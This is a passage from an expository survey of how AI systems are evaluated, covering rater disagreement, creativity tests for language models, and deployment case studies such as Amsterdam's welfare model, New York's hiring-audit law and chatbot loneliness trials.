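If disagreement among readers carries information, an evaluator can keep all their answers and measure how well a model judge predicts the split. Suppose a reply tells a bereaved person that their father had a long life, and 60 of 100 readers find this comforting while 40 find it dismissive. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the judge's prediction is from that split. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the two answers, where p is the share of readers who gave an answer and q is the share the judge predicted. A perfect match scores zero.

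| Predicted split (comforting / dismissive) | Picks the majority answer? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | Yes | 0 |
| 45% / 55% | No | 0.05 |
| 95% / 5% | Yes | 0.56 |

Scoring against the majority label counts the judge that predicts 95% as right and the one that predicts 45% as wrong, even though the second is far closer to the full spread of readers' opinions. The spread is also more useful than the majority label. For example, a counselling service might prefer a plainer reply that almost nobody finds dismissive to one that pleases 60% of people and hurts the rest.

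*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, applies this idea to moral and social values. The World Values Benchmark takes questions from the World Values Survey and words each one in several ways. It records the probability a model gives to each answer, averages across the wordings, and compares the result with the distribution of answers in different countries.

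Johnson tested the method in 2022 on LaMDA and PaLM, two since-retired Google models. Their answers on abortion and religion resembled those of people in the United States. When Johnson combined the answers to place PaLM on a cultural map of the world, PaLM landed nearer to Spain and Luxembourg. The answers on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands.

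The wording of a question changed the answers considerably. LaMDA answered that family was the most important thing in its life when asked how important family was, but that friends mattered more when asked how important or not important family was. Averaging over many wordings reduces this instability. Johnson also corrected for the models' tendency to choose positive answers such as "very important". This step is harder to defend because it replaces a model's general tendency toward certain answers with the tendency found in the survey, the same data Johnson then compares the model with. Some of the resulting similarity to people may therefore come from the correction. The benchmark also used only English prompts, a serious limit for a study of cultural differences.

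Johnson intends the benchmark to describe models, not to set a target for them. Matching a country's answers about homosexual neighbours is not an achievement in itself, and neither is matching its views on empathy. If a third of readers in some country think grieving men should pull themselves together, a judge should be able to predict that, but a chatbot need not give those readers the reply they would like. A chatbot also has to answer an individual, whose reaction may be very different from their country's average.

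### Raters who misread the question

Counting everyone's opinion equally assumes that everyone understands what they are judging. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested this assumption for a fairness rule. They gave 147 people a plain-language version of demographic parity. In the hiring example, this meant that women's share of job offers should equal their share of applicants. Participants answered nine questions about the rule, such as whether it always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants, and then gave their opinion of it.

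People who disagreed with the rule understood it better, averaging 7.02 correct answers out of nine, compared with 5.50 for those who agreed with it. In *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) cite this result as a sign that technical definitions of fairness don't match what the public means by the word.

A larger study by Saha and colleagues, with 349 people and three definitions of fairness, also found that people who understood a rule better tended to like it less. But the link was weak, with a correlation of −0.11, so understanding accounted for only about 1% of the variation in people's opinions. More educated people also understood the rules better, and education might affect opinions about hiring for other reasons. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule can see what is lost by following it. They also warn that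 serious faults may go uncorrected if the people who understand least are the least likely to object.

A poll that reported only the share of people who approved of demographic parity would have included many who had misunderstood it. Empathy ratings can have the same problem. One crowdworker gave a reply top marks for conveying an understanding of the other person's feelings, but cited a sentence about the writer getting back in touch with an old friend, which doesn't mention the other person's feelings. The researchers could tell that this was a misreading rather than a difference of opinion only because the dataset included the rater's reasons as well as the score.

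## Do creativity tests made for people work on language models?

Evaluators of creativity can start from tests that psychologists have used on people for decades, some of which need no raters. By the standard definition, creative work is both new and useful, or at least appropriate. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) shows why both criteria matter with an earlier experiment by Heinen and Johnson, in which people saw a noun and answered with a verb. Random verbs scored highest for novelty and lowest for appropriateness, common verbs scored the reverse, and creative verbs fell in between.

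| Test | What people do | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | List as many uses as they can for an everyday object, such as a brick, in a limited time | Raters judge how unusual the uses are |
| Torrance Tests | Answer questions such as what would happen if people could no longer sleep, or complete unfinished drawings | Raters score the number of ideas, their range and their originality |
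| Consensual assessment | Produce a finished work, such as a story or a design | Experts in the field rate it independently, and the ratings count if the experts largely agree |
| Remote Associates | Find one word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for cottage, Swiss and cake | An answer key |

The Alternative Uses and Torrance tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas. The Remote Associates test measures convergent thinking, the ability to find the one answer that fits. It is the only one of the three that doesn't need raters to score it, but requiring a single right answer is an odd way to test creativity.

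### Ten unrelated nouns

The Divergent Association Task (DAT), which the psychologist Jay Olson and colleagues published in 2021, tests divergent thinking without raters. It takes a few minutes and works like this:

1. The person lists ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, leaving out names and technical terms.
2. A program keeps the first seven valid words, so a misspelling or two does no harm.
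3. The program looks up each word's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The usual source, GloVe, derives 300 numbers per word from the company the word keeps in a huge collection of text.
4. For each of the 21 pairs of words, the program calculates a distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.
5. The score is the average distance multiplied by 100.

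The cosine of two embeddings a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

In the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, Olson gives the example that "cat" is close to "dog" but further from "thimble". Suppose each word had only three numbers, invented here to keep the sums short: cat (4, 3, 0), dog (3, 4, 0) and thimble (0, 0, 5). As vectors, all three have a length of 5, so the bottom of the fraction is always 5 × 5 = 25.

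| Pair | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Cat and thimble | 0 / 25 = 0 | 1.00 |
| Dog and thimble | 0 / 25 = 0 | 1.00 |

The average distance is 0.68, so the score is 68. Someone who replaced "dog" with "hurricane", at (−3, 4, 0), would have three pairs at a distance of 1 and score 100. With real embeddings, people typically score between 50 and 100. The calculation doesn't measure whether the words are useful, so the DAT covers only the first half of the definition of creativity.

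### The comparison with 100,000 people

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, 2026) compared language models with 100,000 people from English-speaking countries who had taken the Divergent Association Task (DAT) on its website. They chose equal numbers of men and women, and of people from each of five age groups. Each model did the task 500 times, each time in a new conversation.

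GPT-4 beat the human average, and Google's GeminiPro roughly matched it. GPT-4-turbo, a later and cheaper version, did worse than GPT-4. The main comparison also included GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and several small open models. In a wider set of models released between January 2023 and June 2025, several beat the human average. None beat the average for the top half of people, and the models fell further short of the average for the top tenth.

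Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues conclude that fears of AI replacing creative professionals are premature. A list of ten nouns is weak evidence for that, and newer models seem to have closed the gap. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) gave the DAT to 55 models, and GPT-5.4 came first with an average of 91.7. People in Olson's original study averaged 78.4, with a standard deviation of 6.4. If human scores follow a bell curve, GPT-5.4 outscored about 98% of those people. The instructions may have helped it, because they didn't forbid technical terms as the human version does, and its lists included "quasar" and "bacterium".

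The human average also varies between studies. It was 76.95 in Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, and 80.86 among the 26,585 people in Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*. A model that scored 80 would count as more creative than the average person in the first study and less creative in the second. Some of the difference may come from scoring, since researchers don't all count the same number of words.

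Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models, from 14 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 2.4 trillion. Larger models generally scored higher, but the gains shrank as the models grew. The published coefficients imply a curve that peaks at roughly 100 billion parameters and then falls. The fall is weak evidence that the largest models do worse, because the researchers fitted a quadratic, and a quadratic with shrinking gains must eventually fall. They also had to estimate the sizes of the closed models.

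Scores also depend on factors that have little to do with talent. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, its average score rose to 85.6, higher than 72% of people's scores. Telling GPT-4 to pick words with varied etymologies also raised its score.

### Random nouns do as well as the models

If more randomness raises the score, pure randomness might raise it further. Nakajima and colleagues tested this with 15 models released between 2022 and early 2025. They compared the models' ordinary DAT scores with two baselines that they regard as having no creativity. The first was a program that drew ten nouns at random from WordNet, a large database of English words. The second was the same models, told to maximise their DAT score.

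No model scored higher than the random nouns at any temperature. Most models scored higher when told to maximise the score than when given the ordinary instruction.

These results depend on a change in the scoring. Nakajima and colleagues used SBERT embeddings instead of GloVe, which tends to place rare words far from everything else and so rewards obscure vocabulary. SBERT does this less. The two methods ranked the models fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. An earlier study by Chen and Ding also found that random nouns generally scored higher than GPT-4.

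The random nouns are the more damaging baseline because a program that picks words at random has no ideas. Telling a model to maximise its score on a test of unrelated words, by contrast, is close to telling it to list unrelated words, so it isn't obvious that one response is creative and the other is cheating. Schapiro and colleagues also wrote a program that starts with a random noun and repeatedly adds the noun furthest, on average, from those already chosen. It averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for the language models.

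The DAT may still work for people. A person can't draw at random from a dictionary of 42,000 nouns and has to use memory and association to get from "cat" to "thimble", which may be what the test measures. A model might do something similar or might have memorised a list of distant words, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

Nakajima and colleagues tried to repair the test by adding the missing half of the definition. In their Conditional Divergent Association Task (CDAT), the model gets a cue word and has to list ten nouns that are related to the cue but different from each other. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash offered "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and seven others. The program scores novelty as in the DAT, and scores appropriateness by how close the words are to the cue:

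appropriateness = 100 × (1 + average cosine between the cue and each word)

A model passes if its words are clearly more appropriate than random nouns across 539 cues, and every model passed. Models that pass are then scored only on novelty. This is an improvement because random nouns can no longer get the highest score.

Smaller, cheaper models mostly scored highest on the CDAT, while larger ones stayed closer to the cue and varied their words less. Nakajima and colleagues hypothesize that training models to be helpful and safe makes them more predictable. The scoring rule also contributes, because a model gains nothing from being more relevant once it has passed. A model that barely passes can therefore beat one with a better balance of relevance and variety. Nakajima and colleagues also plot the two scores against each other and recommend reporting both, which seems wiser than relying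 on the single number.

### Do the scores predict other creative work?

A test with strange features may still be useful if high scorers write better stories. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on haiku, film synopses and very short stories as well as on the DAT. But they scored the writing mainly by the distance between word meanings, which is also how the DAT is scored, so the agreement may come from the similar scoring methods.

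Schapiro and colleagues ran a broader check, comparing models' scores on four tests with their results on seven benchmarks of creative work. Three of the tests were the DAT, the CDAT and Remote Associates. In the fourth, the model builds chains of associated words, such as rock, stone, pebble, beach, and scores higher the further each chain drifts in meaning. The table gives the correlations. Those of 0.44 or more are statistically significant, and the rest are not.

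| Test | Creative writing (three benchmarks) | Variety of answers (two) | Combining concepts (one) | Scientific ideas (one) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAT | 0.49, 0.76, 0.61 | 0.30, 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| CDAT | 0.00, 0.04, 0.29 | 0.25, 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| Association chains | 0.71, 0.71, 0.76 | −0.05, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Remote Associates | 0.62, 0.44, 0.51 | −0.24, −0.02 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

The CDAT, the repaired version of the DAT, fits the definition of creativity better than the original, but it did worst of the tests, and its main score predicted nothing. It apparently has good content validity but poor predictive validity.

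The high correlations could partly reflect general ability, because better models tend to do better on most tests. On one of the writing benchmarks, which ranks models by users' votes, the ranking correlated at 0.87 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam in academic subjects. Schapiro and colleagues therefore removed the part of each benchmark result that the exam could predict, and checked whether the creativity tests predicted the rest. Remote Associates' correlations with creative writing fell to between 0.08 and 0.28, and none were significant, so the test was mostly measuring general ability. The DAT still correlated with creative writing, at 0.39, 0.53 and 0.68, but its correlation with combining concepts dropped from 0.69 to 0.32 and was no longer significant.

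DAT scores seem to carry some information about how well a model writes, but how much is uncertain. Some of the correlations rest on only about 20 models, and two of the three writing benchmarks use model judges, so the DAT may partly be predicting those judges' preferences.

The evidence that these tests identify creative people is not much stronger. Among people, the DAT correlates at 0.32 to 0.51 with the Alternative Uses Test. According to the meta-analyses that Schapiro and colleagues cite, Alternative Uses scores correlate at only about 0.17 to 0.22 with the creative achievements people report, so they account for 3% to 5% of the variation in those achievements.

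No single test does well, perhaps because models don't have one general creative ability. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on eight tasks covering divergent thinking, creative writing, and mathematics and programming. The open model Qwen2.5-72B slightly outscored GPT-4.1 on divergent thinking (0.74 to 0.72) but scored well below it on creative writing (0.39 to 0.52). Measures of novelty hardly agreed with each other. Models whose stories took more surprising turns were, if anything, slightly worse at finding unusual solutions to programming problems (correlation of −0.25).

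Hou and colleagues think this is because novelty always needs a comparison. A story may be new compared with text on the internet, a program compared with known solutions, and a use for a bottle compared with what most people would say. This explanation is sensible, and it means that calling one model "more creative" than another is incomplete without naming the task and what the output is being compared with.

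### What experts make of finished work

An alternative is to have experts in the field judge the finished work. In 2024 Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted the Torrance tests for short stories, with questions about the ending, the originality of the form and the range of perspectives, among other things. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues report that stories by language models passed these tests three to ten times less often than stories by professional writers. The models date from around 2023, so the figure is out of date.

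Experts don't always agree about stories either. For the five story tests that Hou and colleagues kept, agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.40 for originality of thought to 0.66 for originality of theme and content. They dropped any measure with lower agreement. This is consistent with consensual assessment, but it could exclude the kinds of originality that expert readers disagree about.

The largest recent study of professional opinion is *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), from the company Springboards.ai. It recruited 678 people who work in advertising, marketing and strategy. Sixteen models wrote short insights, campaign ideas and "wild ideas" for 100 brands. The professionals made 11,012 comparisons, each time picking the better of two anonymous responses without written criteria.

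Bhat and colleagues turned the choices into a strength θ for each model, using a standard formula in which the chance that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

DeepSeek Chat scored highest at 0.18, and the weakest model scored −0.27. That difference of 0.45 gives the best model a 61% chance of beating the worst, compared with 50% if they were equal, so the ranking hardly matters for an agency choosing a model. The ranking also varied by country, with Americans preferring OpenAI's o3 and Australians and Britons preferring DeepSeek Chat.

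Three model judges then compared the same pairs. Bhat and colleagues gave each judge three different sets of instructions and ranked the models separately for insights, ideas and wild ideas, producing 27 rankings to compare with the human ones. The correlations ranged from 0.04, for Gemini 2.0 Flash judging insights, to 0.63, for Claude 4 Sonnet judging wild ideas. Bhat and colleagues conclude that model judges must not replace expert review.

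The advice is reasonable, but the numbers are not as bad as they look. When 16 models are nearly tied, their order is partly luck, so even a perfect judge would have trouble reproducing it. A correlation across 16 models also has to reach about 0.5 before it can be distinguished from chance, and only five of the 27 did. It would be more informative to know how often a judge and a professional pick the same response in a single comparison, and how often two professionals do. In the studies of empathy, model judges did fairly well in that kind of comparison.

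Bhat and colleagues also gave the models tasks in the style of the Torrance tests, such as listing new uses for a bicycle inner tube, with GPT-4o as the main judge. Originality scores on three kinds of task correlated only weakly with the professionals' ranking (0.33, 0.13 and 0.20). This may be due to the judge as much as the tasks. On tasks like the inner-tube one, nearly every model got full marks for the number and range of its ideas, so those two scores couldn't distinguish between them.

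One would expect that ceiling from tests designed around human limits. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) point out that the Alternative Uses, DAT and Remote Associates tests strain people's working memory, a limit that hardly affects language models, and that models have often seen the test items in training. In their own benchmark, CREATE, models look for connections between real people or things, such as a racing driver and anyone who has been the partner of a particular celebrity. Models score higher for connections that are true, specific and different from one another. Stronger models did better, but longer reasoning didn't always help, and no single model found all the good connections.

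### When everyone gets the same idea

All the ratings so far are of single responses, so they can't show whether many users of the same model get similar ideas.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser let some writers get ideas for a very short story from GPT-4. Readers rated these stories as more creative than the other writers' stories, especially when the writer was not very creative to begin with, but they were also more alike.

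The DAT results illustrate the cause. Schapiro and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, their top scorer, for 40 separate lists at the usual temperature, and 39 of them included "quasar". At that rate, two users who each asked for a list would both get "quasar" about 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another high scorer, included "justice" in all 40 of its lists. Among the 100,000 people, the most common word was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of lists, so two people would both choose it about one time in 5,000.

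Part of the sameness seems to come from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Schapiro and colleagues tested five models before and after this training. The average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different words across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. Someone who looked only at the score would conclude that the training had made the models more creative.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, measured repetition in models' answers to open-ended questions from real chatbot users, such as a request for a new smartwatch feature for older people. Each model's answers to the same question were very similar, and different models often gave similar answers too. Schapiro and colleagues used the published data to estimate the average similarity of a model's own answers, on a scale where 1 means an identical meaning. The averages for the 25 models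 they compared ranged from 0.77 to 0.89, and more capable models tended to give more similar answers. These figures are hard to interpret alone because any two answers about smartwatches for older people will have a lot in common. Scoring a group of people's answers to the same questions in the same way would show how much of the similarity is due to the models.

None of the four creativity tests predicted how varied a model's answers would be, so an evaluator has to measure variety directly by asking the same question many times. Bhat and colleagues collected ten responses to each advertising brief. Gemini 2.5 Pro had among the most varied responses, although the professionals had ranked its campaign ideas near the bottom. Mistral Large tended to repeat itself, but its responses differed from those of the other models, so an agency could get more variety by using it alongside them. Asking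 for "wild ideas" instead of "ideas" also increased the differences between the models.

Raising the temperature is less dependable. It reduced repetition in GPT-4, but when Schapiro and colleagues doubled the temperature for GPT-5.4, "quasar" appeared in all 40 lists.

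## Do test scores hold once a system is in use?

Creativity scores often fail to predict how well a model will do on other creative tasks, let alone how useful it will be to an advertising agency. Buyers have the same problem with fairness and empathy scores. When a city reads that a model is fair, or a counselling service reads that one is empathic, it takes the score as a prediction of how the system will treat people. Checking that prediction requires measuring the system before release and again in use, ideally in the same way. Developers, journalists and auditors have done this, or something close to it, for a few systems.

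### From over 90% to 10%

PeopleLens, Microsoft's smart glasses for children born blind, uses spatial audio to tell the wearer who is nearby and where they are. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes how researchers tried the system with a leading pose model, which finds people in an image, and a face recogniser that was more than 90% accurate in earlier tests. When they ran the whole system on realistic data, in which people didn't always face the camera, it recognised 10% of the people.

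Errors compound when one model depends on another. If the pose model had also been right 90% of the time, and the two models' errors were unrelated, the pair would have been right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). That is still far above 10%, so most of the drop probably came from the harder images, or from one model passing the other images it couldn't use. The score fell to 10% on a test set, without any children wearing the glasses.

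Even the 10% figure would have been a poor guide to the children's experience. When the glasses missed someone because they were pointing at the person's chest, the wearer could often fix the problem by looking up in response to the audio feedback. But users were very perplexed when the glasses named people who had already left. The team settled on ten measures and found two most valuable. One was the time between a person coming into view and the wearer hearing their name, because the children wanted the chance to say hello first. The other was how often a wrong identification lasted for three or more consecutive frames, since the system corrected briefer mistakes by itself.

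### Errors that the users wanted

Pregnancy Justice, a US legal advocacy group, tracks prosecutions related to pregnancy, pregnancy loss or birth. Since November 2024, a classifier has sent the group news articles that may describe such cases. Staff mark whether each article is relevant, and Northeastern University's *Beyond Accuracy* reports that nearly 40% were not.

This figure is the share of retrieved articles that were irrelevant, though the researchers call it a false positive rate. They thought it barely better than chance, but that depends on how many of the articles the classifier had to choose from were relevant. If only one in ten was, a random selection would have been 90% irrelevant.

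Much of the trouble came from words such as "midwives", which were common in real news reports but absent from the articles the researchers had collected for training. Retraining the classifier on the staff's labels cut its false positive rate from 55% to about 10%. Two larger language models reached 7%, but they took 31 and 105 times as long to run, and the group and the researchers agreed that the gain didn't justify the extra energy.

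The researchers also considered a stricter cutoff, which would have removed more irrelevant articles but lost some relevant ones. Pregnancy Justice's staff then said they wanted the irrelevant articles, because reports on related policies and criminal cases helped them understand the context of prosecutions. A group with less time to read might have preferred the stricter cutoff. The researchers give no score from before release, so we can't tell how far performance fell. But the case does show that results counted as errors can be ones that users want.

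### Amsterdam's corrected model

In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens each welfare application and can refer suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. Officials hoped it would reduce bias and lead to fewer investigations, with a higher share of them justified.

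Amsterdam trained its welfare model, Smart Check, on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the model's code and had the city run tests on the city's confidential records. It worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and the Pulitzer Center also published their article as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

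The city measured fairness by the false positive share, the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags divided by the group's total size. Officials chose it because a needless investigation is a burden, and they wanted all groups to bear it equally. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much the choice of measure mattered.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
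|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes.

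Before the live pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

Amsterdam responded by reweighting the training data, giving more weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had done nothing wrong and less to cases in which they had. It did the opposite for Western applicants. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, reported that the model treated groups more equally than the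 existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The pilot ran in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 live applications. The register dates it to April to July, and Lighthouse to June to August. The table shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Stage | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, before the pilot | Non-Dutch, especially non-Western | Men, by 14% |
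| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying applications that should have been flagged. Lighthouse found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than others, a difference the city hadn't looked for. Reweighting by nationality had widened that gap.

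The model produced too many flags because more than half of the cases in its training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of actual welfare recipients. A higher cutoff could have fixed this. Lighthouse doesn't claim to know why the bias reversed. The pilot's pattern matched that of the caseworkers, so the staff who checked the flags may have influenced the results, since the city admitted that its labels involved subjective judgment.

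Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 were wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. With twice as many wrongful flags in each group, the same 22% gap would be much harder to attribute to chance.

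Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating". He and others wanted to test for about another year. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot whose algorithm contained "enormous bias". The city went back to its caseworkers, who had also shown bias, against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that going back to caseworkers was also a decision about fairness, although nobody had to defend it as one.

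### New York's impact ratio

New York City requires employers to measure fairness with data from actual use. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must get an independent bias audit of the tool every year and post a summary online. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) defines the main measure:

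impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In the rule's example, 100 Hispanic women apply for a job and 40 get an interview, a selection rate of 40%. If the most selected group has a rate of 50%, the ratio for Hispanic women is 0.80. If only 35 get an interview, the ratio falls to 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by US regulators, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination and warrants a closer look. Like demographic parity, the ratio compares only how often the tool selects people from each group, so it can't show whether the tool selects the best candidates.

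When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is a perfect 1. But the 20 highest scorers could all be men, and an employer that interviewed only those 20 would see no women. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, a company that carries out such audits.

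Auditors must normally use records of real applicants, but they may combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that contributed data can then rely on the combined result, which may misrepresent that employer's own hiring, as in this invented example.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower group's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
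| Employer 2 | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Combined | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.90 |

Employer 1 could post the 0.90, even though its own applicants from group B face a ratio of 0.60.

The law also sets no minimum ratio. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department explains that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

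### The audits that employers publish

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students at Cornell University checked how employers were complying by searching 391 employers' websites in late 2023, as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. An employer without a report may have no such tool or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

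Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This can be rational because a low published ratio might help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the fine for not publishing. Auditors are also allowed to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the reports omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

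The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses, and it dates from the law's first months. A later audit by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the right department. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

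These failures to follow the law don't establish that any particular tool discriminates, but they prevent anyone from using the published ratios to judge whether hiring in New York has become fairer. Measuring a tool on real applicants avoids unrealistic test data, but it doesn't help the public much if employers can withhold bad results.

### Do supportive replies leave people better off?

For empathy, the equivalent of a wrongful flag is a reply that readers rate highly but that doesn't help the recipient. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally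 expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use.

The expressive voice was the closest thing in the trial to a more empathic chatbot. People who used it ended the month slightly less lonely than people who used text, but so did people who used the neutral voice, by about the same amount (regression coefficients of −0.03 and −0.04 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4). Both voice groups were also less dependent on the chatbot than the text group.

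These comparisons adjust for conversation time, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 minutes with text. If an expressive voice does harm by keeping people talking, this adjustment would hide some of that harm. Personal conversations, which presumably gave the model more reason to be supportive, left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, though less dependent.

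People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but they didn't assign how long each person used it. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and then talked to ChatGPT more. The preregistered research questions listed in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) were about the voice and the type of conversation, not time spent.

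Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly across all the groups over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the seasons as other possible causes. Participants also received $100 and used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, so their results are weak evidence about people who spend their evenings with an AI companion.

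Studies that compare chatbots with alternatives have had mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness temporarily, in some cases over a week. It helped more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The relief seemed to come from feeling heard, which suggests that empathy ratings capture something useful in the short term. In another study, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned human peer, but the human pairs had the advantage of having met briefly beforehand. A six-week study found that college students who used a wellness companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who weren't assigned one.

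Results for older adults are too uncertain to be of much use. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a review covering both chatbots and robots, combined three randomized trials with 190 participants. The average effect was a reduction in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23.

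*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less interaction with people. The companion may not be the cause, since people who are already withdrawing from others may be more likely to turn to one.

The evidence is stronger for therapy chatbots, which deliver a specific treatment such as exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a scoping review, treats their short-term relief of symptoms as better established than the benefits of companion chatbots. It also notes that researchers have documented dependence in some groups of users but have not measured how common it is overall. A therapy chatbot may help because of its exercises rather than its kind wording, and comparing it with both a general chatbot and no chatbot would help to separate the two. *Effectiveness of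 a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) used this design in a pilot study, assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. With about 60 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

To find out whether a higher empathy score means a better outcome, researchers would have to give some people high-scoring replies and others low-scoring replies from an otherwise similar system, and follow both groups for weeks. A study that tests only the chatbot as a whole can't answer this question.

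### Are these just selected failures?

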